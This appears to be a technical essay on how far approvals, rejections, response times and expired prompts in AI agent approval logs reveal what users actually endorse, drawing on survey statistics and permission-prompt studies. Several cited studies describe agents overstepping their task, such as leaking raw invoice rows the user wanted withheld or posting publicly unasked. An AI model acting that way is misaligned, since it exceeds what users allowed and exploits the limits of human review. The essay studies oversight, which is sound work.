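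These reviewers check whether an action is safe, but a safe action can still be one the user doesn't want. Even so, a g of 78% looks too low for Claude Code, because it would mean that a developer who read every prompt would refuse more than one in five. Few people would probably tolerate such an agent.

A higher g would predict too few rejections. If g were 97% and users read 13.6% of prompts, they would reject only 0.4% of all prompts, about a seventh of the actual rate. So real users probably catch more bad actions than the testers did, read more carefully when something is wrong, or sometimes reject actions that were fine.

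A builder can check how much approvals show for a particular agent by drawing a random sample of approved actions and asking the user to judge them again, with no time pressure and with the full effects of each proposed action shown. If the user read everything the first time, they should endorse nearly all of them. With the values from the tester study, they would reject about 20 in every 100. A sample of 100 is enough to distinguish these cases, since the margin of error at an 80% endorsement rate is about eight points. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used a similar step at the end of its simulated day, when participants marked each completed action as fine, unwanted or uncertain. The user should see each proposal as it stood at the time, because knowing how an action turned out changes people's opinion of it.

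A change in the agent's quality offers another check. In the model, if g falls by ten points, the approval rate falls by 10 × a points. If a new version of the agent makes noticeably worse proposals, by a measure that doesn't rely on the user's approvals, and the approval rate barely moves, the user isn't reading much.

### Reading without understanding

Careful reading doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the relevant information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv and later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

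Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt. The first prompt showed a short description, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. The fourth arranged the same facts around the combined consequence of those steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts. An approval multiplies the odds that a request is safe by the share of safe requests approved divided by the share of unsafe requests approved. A rejection multiplies the odds that a request is unsafe by the share of unsafe requests rejected divided by the share of safe requests rejected.

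| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Factor for an approval | Factor for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 | 5.4 |

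People who saw the short description spent a median of 16 seconds on it, plenty of time to read it, and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Fuller prompts made an approval about twice as informative but hardly changed how informative a rejection was. An approval log should therefore store exactly what the user could see. With only 20 people per group, the figures are rough, and the gap in unsafe approvals between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

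According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), coding agents' approval prompts also show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The table also shows that rejections are less decisive than in the simple model, because the short-description group turned down 8.3% of safe requests. If 950 of 1,000 proposals were safe, users rejecting at that group's rates would turn down about 79 safe proposals and 22 or 23 unsafe ones, so more than three-quarters of their rejections would be mistakes. Claude Code users can't be that suspicious, since they reject only 3% of prompts in total. But if one in three of those rejections were a mistake, the estimate of g would rise from 78% to 85%.

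*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game with many more mistaken rejections. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in all. They blocked a harmless command that clears old build output 45% of the time. For a command to display a shell settings file, 45.9% approved. Displaying the file is risky only if the developer keeps passwords or keys in it, so whether a rejection is a mistake depends on the user.

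Users may also approve an action that goes beyond the task because they want it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds had to approve or reject every action in a simulated day, and they spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. But 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved an unrequested public post about the trip. They were clearly distinguishing between the actions, and many may have been glad of the call.

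Participants had also stated beforehand what such an assistant should be allowed to do, and the outcomes matched those preferences 75.2% of the time. Participants in another group, which set standing rules, approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case or stopped paying attention, but the approvals alone do not show which.

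### Test prompts

The most direct way to estimate a is to insert test prompts that the user would certainly refuse. The user should agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will come. Approving a test prompt must have no effect, and the builder must remove the test answers from the data used for learning.

How many dangerous commands people catch depends heavily on whether they expect them. Players in Wauters' game knew that some commands were threats, and about 34% were. They missed a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones, while testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The people and the commands differed, but much of the gap is probably because the players were watching for threats. A user who has just agreed to tests will be watching closely too, so early results will overstate how much attention the user ordinarily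 pays.

Tests should therefore be rare, but this means it takes a long time to get a usable estimate of how often one person catches them. If a user catches one of ten tests, their true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. A builder will usually have to pool results from many users, which hides the differences between them.

The content of a test also matters, because whether a user rejects a dangerous command depends on both reading it and knowing enough to recognize the danger. To test reading alone, the builder could use a mistake that anyone would notice, such as a dentist's appointment at three in the morning, or a line in the proposal asking the user to press "reject". Even then, people may read only part of the screen. The threat that Wauters' players missed most often was a script with a harmless-sounding name, which 64.7% approved although the text just above the prompt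 showed the script sending data to an outside server.

### Reading time and response time

Logs can record how long each proposal was open before the user answered, with no extra work for the user. At four words a second, a 120-word email takes 30 seconds to read, so a user who approves it after three seconds can't have read it all. The share of approvals that came after enough time to read the whole proposal gives a rough upper limit on the share the user read in full.

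The time a proposal stays open gives only a rough limit on how much the user read. A proposal may stay open for ten minutes while the user is on the phone. A quick approval isn't always careless, since the user may have watched the agent write the email, or may need only the supplier's name and the amount to decide. The limit also applies only to reading, which can guarantee little, as the volunteers who spent 16 seconds on a short description show.

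Recent research uses response time for something more ambitious, to measure how strongly a person prefers one option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a model in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. Applied to an approval, let r be the strength of the user's preference for approving over rejecting, b the height of the threshold and t₀ the time needed to take in the question. Then

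P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2br)) and average time = t₀ + b × tanh(br) / r.

With b = 1, a user with r = 2 approves 98.2% of the time, and one with r = 4 approves 99.97% of the time. It would take a great many answers to distinguish these users by their choices alone. It would take far fewer using their decision times, which average 0.48 and 0.25 units. Sawarni and colleagues prove that adding response times greatly reduces estimation error when preferences are strong, and they confirm the advantage in experiments on image preferences. This makes response times attractive for approval logs, where nearly every answer is the same.

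Field evidence supports the pattern for decisions to accept or reject a single offer. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found that buyers and sellers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The link between offer quality and response time was half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. More experienced sellers decided faster and were more willing to accept, so a user's answers may well speed up over the months even if their preferences stay the same.

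Differences between people and tasks can hide the signal in response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar responses, such as those from the same person, and uses the order of the times rather than their length. In tests with simulated times, it performed as well as a standard method that ignores time while using 61% to 83% as much data. For an approval log, sensible groups would be proposals of the same kind and similar length, shown to the same user.

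None of these methods solves the main problem, which is that reflexive approvals are also fast. The evidence model assumes that the person is weighing the options, so a user who clicks "approve" without looking would appear to have a very strong preference for approving. Comparing answers within groups would still rank the unread approvals highest. This is much less of a problem on eBay, where users have money at stake and can take in a price at a glance. None of the three studies used permission prompts. A builder who wants to try response times should first set aside every approval that came too fast for the user to have read the prompt, and then check on a sample of re-judged actions whether the faster of the remaining approvals are the ones the user endorses most firmly.

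### Edits and undos

Edits and rejections put a lower limit on how many drafts the user read. In the running log, the user answered 100 email drafts, rejecting 60 and approving 40. If they read the drafts they rejected and edited ten of the 40 they approved, they read at least 70 of the 100. The user also answered 600 calendar proposals, which have no text to edit. By the same reasoning, the 40 rejections there show only that the user read at least 40 proposals, or about 7%. This difference comes largely from what each kind of proposal lets the user do, so it doesn't show that the user neglects the calendar.

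Undos give evidence of a user's preferences after the agent has acted. Many developers wait until then to check the work properly. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% said they review the result once the agent has finished. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because users can review the changes later through version control. A developer who approves such an edit without reading it may only mean that the agent should carry on for now. Whether they keep the edit is then better evidence of endorsement than the approval was.

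Not every undo means the action was unwanted. A user may move a dentist's appointment again because the dentist fell ill, which is no evidence that they didn't want the change they approved. Unwanted actions can also go without an undo. This is more common with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, where the lack of an undo carries no information. Users also fail to notice some unwanted changes. Suppose a user reverses 14 of the 560 calendar changes they approved, each time because they hadn't wanted it. If they notice half of all unwanted changes, the true number is about 28, and if they notice one in ten, it is about 140. The log doesn't show what share they notice, but asking the user about a random sample of the changes they left alone would.

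## What to do with proposals that expire unanswered

An approval shows at least that the user pressed a button, but 300 of the 1,000 proposals in the running log expired without any response. A builder who drops these proposals or counts them as rejections is making an assumption about why the user stayed silent.

### What silence can mean

A proposal such as the webinar invitation can lapse for at least five reasons.

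| Why the proposal expired | What the user wanted | What the software might record |
|---|---|---|
| The user never saw it | Unknown | No sign that anyone opened it |
| The user was undecided | No firm view yet | Opened, perhaps several times |
| The user mildly objected | No | Opened and soon closed |
| The user got to it too late | Unknown | Opened after the deadline |
| The user settled the matter elsewhere | Often yes | The same change, made by hand |

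A proposal can expire even though the user wanted the change. For example, if the user calls the dentist and moves an appointment, the assistant's proposal to move it will expire. Counting that expiry as a rejection would teach the learner that the user didn't want the appointment moved. Abandoned pull requests, which are proposed code changes that nobody accepts or turns down, are just as ambiguous.

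The mix of reasons for silence depends on what happens at the deadline. If the action is cancelled unless the user approves it, users who object can ignore the proposal, so silence is more likely to mean no. If the assistant writes "I'll send this at five unless you object", users who object have to answer, and silence is more likely to mean yes. A builder who changes the default should record the date of the change in the log, because the same user's silence means something different afterwards.

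### Ignored requests in Chrome

Web browsers provide a large body of evidence on unanswered requests. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome, covering websites' requests to send notifications or use the visitor's location, microphone or camera. Chrome shows these requests in a small box below the address bar. The user can allow the request, deny it, dismiss it with an "x", or ignore it and carry on browsing.

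Users ignored 42.7% of the requests, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%. The approval rate is 62% if it is calculated only from the requests users allowed or denied, which make up less than a quarter of the total, but it falls to 14.6% if every ignored or dismissed request counts as a refusal.

Chrome's defaults probably explain part of this. A denial is permanent, but a site can ask again on the next visit if the user ignored or dismissed its request. Someone who might want the feature later has a good reason not to press "deny".

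Harbach also surveyed 4,544 people who had just ignored a request and could choose more than one reason. About 30.4% said they hadn't noticed the request, and 30.6% gave a reason related to the feature, such as not needing it. Another 17.3% wanted to decide later, 15.5% wanted the box to go away, and 18.8% couldn't remember what they had done. Microphone and camera requests account for 40% of these responses but only about 1% of the requests that users ignored. Reweighting the responses to match actual use hardly changes the share who hadn't noticed (29%), but it reduces the share who wanted to decide later to about 11%.

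Only 0.4% to 2.0% of the people invited to the survey after ignoring a request began the questionnaire, depending on the permission. People who overlook permission requests probably overlook survey invitations too, so the true share who hadn't noticed the request may be well above three in ten.

Users were also more responsive if they had clicked or typed on the page in the previous five seconds. They ignored 25.1% of requests, compared with 46.1% otherwise, and allowed 29.8%, compared with 11.7%. These percentages won't carry over to agents, which mostly work on tasks the user has given them, but an approval log should still record whether the user was active when a proposal appeared. It should also record the proposal's place in the list, which affects whether the user looks at it and has to be corrected for separately.

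### Dropping expiries or counting them as rejections

Some learning systems treat silence as a refusal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion system in which the programmer presses Tab to accept a model's suggestion. If the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the editor reports "accepted=False". The system uses these reports as the reward for training the model.

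Typing something else is a normal way to turn down a suggestion, so RLinf's rule reasonably counts it as a rejection. The rule also counts ten seconds without a keypress, which is much weaker evidence because the programmer may still be reading or may have stepped away. RLinf didn't have enough real users to test the rule, so a language model rated the completions instead. The average rating rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 with training, but this is not evidence that programmers who press nothing for ten seconds are rejecting the suggestion.

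The choice of rule makes a large difference in the running log. Suppose the user reads every proposal they answer, so that each answer matches their considered endorsement, and let g be the share of all 1,000 proposals they would endorse. Dropping the expired proposals gives an estimate of 86% for g, while counting them as rejections gives 60%. The bounds are still 60% and 90%. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of proposals that expired.

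A few symbols show why the log can't narrow this range. Let r₁ be the share of proposals the user answers among those they would approve, and r₀ the share they answer among those they would reject. Then

g × r₁ = 0.6 and (1 − g) × r₀ = 0.1.

The share of expiries is whatever remains after approvals and rejections, so it doesn't supply a third equation. That leaves two equations for three unknowns, and every row below produces exactly 600 approvals, 100 rejections and 300 expiries.

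| g | r₁ | r₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 72% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 86% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An analyst who drops expired proposals assumes that r₁ and r₀ are equal. Weighting by kind of proposal gave 80%, which is correct only if, within each kind, silence is unrelated to the user's opinion. A longer log would not narrow the range.

Knowing the default can narrow the range for g a little. If silence cancels the action and the user answers proposals they like at least as often as the others (r₁ ≥ r₀), g lies between 60% and 86%. If silence lets the action go ahead and the user answers proposals they dislike at least as often as the others, g lies between 86% and 90%. Both ranges depend on a guess about the user, who might, for example, make a point of rejecting bad proposals even when silence would cancel them.

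### Asking again about a random sample

The most reliable way to learn what an unanswered proposal meant is to ask the user. Survey statisticians have followed up with nonrespondents since Hansen and Hurwitz published the technique in 1946. *On Improvement in Estimating Population Parameter(s) Using Auxiliary Information* (2013) explains that the researcher draws a random subsample of the nonrespondents, collects answers from everyone in it, and uses those answers to represent all the nonrespondents.

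Suppose the assistant picks 60 of the 300 expired proposals at random and asks the user about them again. The user approves 24, or 40%, which suggests they would have approved about 120 of the 300. Adding the 600 they did approve gives 720 approvals, so g is 72%, r₁ is 600/720, or 0.83, and r₀ is 100/280, or 0.36. This user answers proposals they would approve more than twice as often as proposals they would reject.

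Sampling only 60 of the 300 expired proposals gives g a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to reject the weighted estimate of 80%. That estimate implies that the user would have approved 200 of the 300, or about 40 of the 60 sampled. A follow-up sample can therefore test whether answers are missing at random, which is impossible with the log alone.

Some of the second requests may expire too. If the user approves 20, rejects 30 and doesn't answer the other 10, then between 20 and 30 of the 60 would have been approved. Scaled up to the 300, that gives 100 to 150 more approvals, so g lies between 70% and 75%, or roughly 67% and 78% with sampling error. This is much narrower than the original 30 points, even though a sixth of the second requests expired.

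*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) sets out the conditions for such a sample in medical records. Cases must be chosen for follow-up at random, with probabilities that depend only on recorded facts, and every group of incomplete cases must have some chance of being chosen. If some follow-ups fail, the recorded facts must be enough to predict which ones. This is hard to believe when the second contact uses the same method as the first, because whatever stopped people from responding will probably stop them again. The paper's example is to follow up gaps in electronic records by telephone or detailed chart review. For an agent, a short review when the user next opens the assistant would be better than a second notification on the same phone.

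Users' answers about an expired proposal may change with time. A user asked in December about an October webinar knows whether they missed anything, and their plans may have changed. The assistant should therefore select one in five expiring proposals at random and ask about each within a day or so of its expiry. It should show the original proposal and ask whether the user would have approved it at the time. Even so, the answer is hypothetical if the action is no longer possible, and people may say yes more readily when the action won't follow.

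A second question could ask why the proposal went unanswered, with the five reasons from the first table as options. The learner can use the answer "I'd already done it" as a positive example. If the user hadn't seen the proposal, the builder has a reason to change the notifications.

The builder can train on the follow-up answers directly. Each of the 60 had a known one-in-five chance of being selected, so it counts five times, while each of the original 700 answers counts once. The builder can also follow up different kinds of proposals at different rates, such as every expired payment but only one calendar change in ten, as long as the weights are adjusted to match those rates.

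### Randomising the deadline

Asking again costs the user some time, so a builder may prefer to model the silence. The best-known method is the selection model that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. Castell and Sillard (2021), in *The Treatment of Endogenous Selection Bias in Household Surveys by Heckman Model*, explain how to use it when people don't respond to a survey. Applied to proposals, it has two equations:

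liking = α + βx + ε

readiness to answer = γ + δx + κz + η

The user answers if readiness is above zero. As before, x stands for the recorded facts about the proposal, and z is a variable that affects whether the user answers but not what they want. The unexplained parts, ε and η, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, silence gives no information beyond x about how much the user likes the proposal. If ρ is positive, the user on average likes answered proposals more than otherwise similar ones that expired.

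When liking is a measured quantity, such as a rating, the analyst can fit the model in two steps. The first step fits the readiness equation to every proposal, since the log records x, z and whether an answer came for all of them. Using m = γ + δx + κz from that fit, the analyst computes λ = φ(m)/Φ(m), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(m) is the probability of an answer. λ is large for proposals that were unlikely to get an answer. The second step fits liking to x and λ among the answered proposals, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρ times the spread of ε. Approvals are yes or no, so for them the analyst would add a threshold to the liking equation and fit both equations together.

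Without the variable z, λ depends only on x, and the estimate of ρ comes entirely from the assumption that the errors are normal, which nobody can check for proposals that expired unanswered. Castell and Sillard recommend creating z by giving random subsamples different survey procedures. An agent's builder could do the same by randomising each proposal's deadline or sending time.

Suppose the assistant makes 2,000 proposals and gives a random half of them 24 hours and the other half two hours.

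| Deadline | Approved | Rejected | Expired | Approval rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 600 | 100 | 300 | 86% |
| Two hours | 360 | 28 | 612 | 93% |

Both halves contain the same mix of proposals, apart from chance. If silence were unrelated to the user's opinion, the two approval rates would be about equal. Instead, the rate falls as more answers come in, which suggests that the proposals still unanswered after 24 hours are even less popular.

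To estimate g, the analyst needs one more assumption, such as that the shorter deadline divides the odds of an answer by the same factor whether or not the user likes the proposal. That leaves four unknowns (g, r₁, r₀ and the factor) and four counts of answers. The only solution has g at 72% and the factor at 5, with r₁ falling from 0.83 to 0.50 and r₀ from 0.36 to 0.10.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the short deadline divided the odds by 4 instead of 5 for the proposals the user dislikes, the second row would have about 34 rejections instead of 28, and the analyst would estimate g at 75%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. One person's log will rarely be long enough for a precise estimate.

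*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) relies on the same assumption, that the randomised treatment's effect on who responds doesn't depend on the opinion being measured. If a treatment brought in only supporters of President Biden, the model could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the survey had underestimated his support. In a 2019 survey of US adults, Bailey's method put support for Donald Trump in the Midwest ten percentage points higher than ordinary weighting did. No official count of approval existed to show which estimate was right.

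Deadlines and sending times can violate the assumption. A countdown may lead a user to approve hastily, so the shorter deadline should not be conspicuous. A proposal sent at eleven at night may reach the user in a different mood, and some actions lose their value by morning.

Another option is to send reminders at random. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey of professors that randomised both incentives and reminders. About 1.9% of those who got neither completed the survey, compared with about 4.5% of those who got both incentives and two reminders, and the reminders had a much larger effect than the incentives. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) also used randomised incentives and reminders for a Heckman correction, in a survey that went to 131,672 people and got 4,388 completed responses. When 97% of people don't respond, the correction depends heavily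 on the model, but this is much less of a problem for an approval log in which 30% of proposals expire.

### Learning from reminders

If an agent asks more than once, the log records how many requests each answer took. Survey researchers call this callback data. A simple way to use it is to assume that people who never responded resemble those who responded late.

Suppose the assistant sends one reminder for each of the 300 proposals that lapsed, and the user then approves 90 and rejects 45.

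| | Would approve | Would reject | Share who would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first request | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Answered the reminder | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Never answered | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The bounds are now 69% and 85.5%. If the 165 proposals still unanswered resemble those in the middle row, the user would approve 110 of them, and g would be 80%. But the approval rate fell between the first request and the reminder, and it may well fall further.

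Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, show that with a yes-or-no question and two requests, the data supply four numbers but there are five unknowns: g, and the chances of an answer to each request, separately for people who would say yes and people who would say no. They therefore add an assumption, called stableness of resistance, that the answer a person would give has the same effect on the odds of responding both times. For example, if liking a proposal multiplies the odds of an answer by nine at the first request, it also multiplies them by nine at the reminder.

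With this assumption, the counts in the table have only one solution, in which the user would approve 720 of the 1,000 proposals but only 30 (18%) of the 165 that never got an answer. At the first request, the odds of an answer are 5 for a proposal the user likes (600 answered, 120 not) and 5/9 for one they dislike (100 answered, 180 not). At the reminder, the odds are 3 (90 answered, 30 not) and 1/3 (45 answered, 135 not). At both requests, the odds of an answer are 9 times as high for a proposal the user likes as for one they dislike.

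*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) examines a rare case in which the true figure is known. It uses a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election, in which 1,312 of 3,892 people responded to the first mailing, 495 to the second and 2,085 to neither. Turnout was 87.9% among the first group and 81.9% among the second. The official turnout of 66.4% implies that only 42.4% of those who never responded had voted.

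| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Respondents only | 86.2% |
| Adjusting for age, education and other recorded facts | 80.6% |
| Using late respondents in place of the silent | 84.2% |
| Callback model | 66.5% |
| Official figure | 66.4% |

The callback model's estimate was very close to the official figure, but this was partly luck, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 54.8% to 78.1%. Other versions of the model gave estimates between 61.1% and 72.9%. The survey also relied on self-reported voting, so false claims could explain some of the gap between respondents and the official figure. Still, the simpler methods were all at least 14 points too high, and using late respondents to represent nonrespondents was little better than ignoring nonrespondents.

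Miao and colleagues say that the observed data cannot test their assumption. It is most believable when the two requests are close together and nothing changes in between, but an agent's reminder may itself change how the user responds. A user who ignored a proposal because they mildly disliked it may reject it at the reminder just to stop the questions, and liking would then have a weaker effect on the odds of an answer than it did the first time. The model also requires every proposal to have some chance of an answer, so reminders will not help if the user has muted the assistant.

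### Late answers and longer deadlines

A proposal can also expire before the user gets around to answering it. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends before some patients are diagnosed, and they call such cases censored. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, examine mixture cure models, which have one part for whether the event will ever happen and another for when. In an approval log, the event would be an approval and the end of the study would be the deadline.

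The times of the recorded approvals can indicate whether a longer deadline would have produced many more. Suppose 540 of the 600 approvals came within two hours, 55 in the next ten hours and only five in the last twelve. A longer deadline would probably have added few. If approvals were still coming in steadily at hour 23, the analyst couldn't distinguish proposals that would have been approved late from those that would never have been approved. Cure models need an observation period long enough for the curve of cumulative approvals to flatten.

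However, a flat curve does not mean that the user disliked the remaining proposals, because they can't approve a proposal they never saw, even if they would have liked it. The model therefore estimates which proposals the user would eventually approve. This helps in choosing a deadline but leaves open the main question of whether the user disliked the proposals that expired.

### When the log contains only approvals

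Some products have no "reject" button, or store rejections and expiries together as "not approved". Each approval is then a positive example, and the remaining proposals are a mixture of ones the user would have approved and ones they would have rejected. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. In the running log, merging the two outcomes would widen the bounds from 60–90% to 60–100%, because the 100 known refusals could no longer be distinguished from expiries.

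Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, write the basic relation as a product. For a proposal with recorded facts x,

chance of a recorded approval = preference × propensity.

Preference is the chance that the user likes a proposal, and propensity is the chance that they approve a proposal they like. Most methods assume that propensity is the same for every proposal. If it is, ranking proposals by recorded approvals also ranks them by preference, even if that propensity is unknown. The assumption fails if, for instance, users leave long drafts unanswered more often than short ones they like equally well.

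Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, try to estimate both factors. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a reward model, which scores a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. Instead of ratings, it uses signs of satisfaction such as a user copying a response. They write this as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act, and Y is 1 if the user copies it. (Their Y is recorded feedback, unlike the considered endorsement Y in an approval log.)

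The two hidden variables define four groups.

| Group | Likes it (Y*) | Acts (T) | Copies it (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copied response must belong to the positive and active group. An uncopied response could belong to any of the other three, so ImplicitRM gives it a probability of belonging to each. Let q be the current estimate of the preference and t that of the propensity. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probabilities for an uncopied response are

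negative and active: (1 − q)t / (1 − qt)

positive and passive: q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

negative and passive: (1 − q)(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

With q = 0.8 and t = 0.5, these come to 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The method therefore treats the uncopied response as two-thirds liked, whereas a naive learner would treat it as disliked.

Training then alternates between two steps. The first computes the group probabilities and holds them fixed. The second adjusts the two estimates to fit them, by minimising

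−[w log q + (1 − w) log(1 − q)] for the preference, and

−[v log t + (1 − v) log(1 − t)] for the propensity.

Here w is the total probability of the two positive groups, and v is the total probability of the two active groups. Both equal 1 for a copied response. Each estimate comes from its own small neural network on top of the same frozen language model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct and that, for a given response, whether the user acts is independent of whether they like it. In an approval log, the second assumption would require r₁ and r₀ to be equal for proposals with the same recorded facts, which the follow-up sample in the running example contradicted.

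The tests used three public collections of rated responses. R² is the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain. The naive method counts every uncopied response as disliked, and the best rival is the strongest of the other methods tested.

| Data | Naive method | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
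| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

The improvement over the naive method is large, so counting silence as dislike was clearly harmful here. The improvement over the best competing method is only 0.03 to 0.05.

The researchers simulated this feedback from the ratings rather than collecting it from real users. The chance of acting was 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one. They then hid some of the liked responses at random, so every liked response had the same chance of being hidden. Methods that assume a constant propensity are designed for this situation, so the tests don't show how well ImplicitRM works when the propensity varies between responses. The simulation also made the chance of acting depend on whether the response was liked, contrary to the assumption in the proof.

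### Separating preference from propensity

If the data show only the product of two factors, many pairs of factors fit equally well. A copying rate of 40% could mean that users like 80% of responses and act on half of those, that they like half and act on 80% of those, or that they like 40% and always act on those. Furmańczyk and colleagues call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general". They prove that if both factors follow logistic curves, the data determine the two curves but not which is the preference and which is the propensity to act.

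ImplicitRM does not escape this problem. Suppose q and t multiply to the true copying rate. The average target for the preference estimate is then

qt × 1 + (1 − qt) × q(1 − t)/(1 − qt) = qt + q(1 − t) = q.

Training therefore does not push q or t to change, even if they are wrong. Swapping the two networks also leaves the combined objective unchanged, since their formulas mirror each other. The preference network evidently learned something close to preference in the tests, but the objective does not guarantee this.

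Weng and Engelhard showed how badly this can fail by simulating 4,000 patients, each with four features. Two determined whether a patient had the condition, and the other two determined how soon a diagnosis came. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Main setting | Diagnosis time unrelated to the features |
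|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the problem | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Both factors, all four features in each | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Both factors, propensity limited to its true features | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With all the features available to both parts, the model did worse than a method that ignored the problem. A score of 0.24 means it ranked most pairs of patients the wrong way round, which happens when the propensity part has learned the condition. It reached 0.90 in only one of 13 settings. Limiting the propensity part to the right features solved the problem, but the analyst has to know which features those are. For an agent, candidates include the length of the deadline and whether the phone was on silent. A randomised deadline is the safest choice because the builder knows it is unrelated to what the user wants.

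Another possibility is to find cases where one factor is already known. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests looking for examples that are certain to be positive. If the user has asked for a reminder every Friday and a Friday reminder expires, the expiry almost certainly reflects the user's propensity to answer. The log would need such examples for every circumstance that affects answering, such as late evenings and busy mornings, and few logs will have them.

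It would also help to record whether the user opened each proposal. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) shows that with separate data on whether people encountered an item, a learner can start from a guess about their preferences and repeatedly improve it until it converges on the truth. This again requires exposure to be unrelated to preference after accounting for the recorded facts. Under that assumption, if a log shows that the user opened 50% of all proposals and approved 40% of all proposals, and the user always approves what they open and like, then they like 80% of proposals.

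Asking users again about a sample of expired proposals requires fewer assumptions. Suppose users approve 40% of proposals and let the rest expire. They might like 80% of all proposals and act on half of those, in which case they would like two-thirds of the expired ones. Or they might like half of all proposals and act on 80% of those, in which case they would like only a sixth of the expired ones. Asking again about 60 expired proposals would produce about 40 approvals in the first case and 10 in the second.

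## How to use rejection reasons that only some people give

In the running log, the user gave a reason for only 30 of the 100 rejections. A builder who wants to use these reasons to improve the agent has a selected sample, just as with the answers, because the user chose which rejections to explain.

### Pull requests as a public approval log

Companies rarely publish their approval logs, but coding agents leave a similar record in public. An agent proposes a code change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers approve by merging it or reject by closing it without merging. Some requests instead expire, closing automatically after a period without activity. Maintainers can explain their decision in a comment, but they don't have to. Most of the research draws on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub.

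The person who approves or rejects a change is not always the agent's user. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project, and that this developer may close the request without comment. In other cases, the maintainer is a stranger who never asked for the change.

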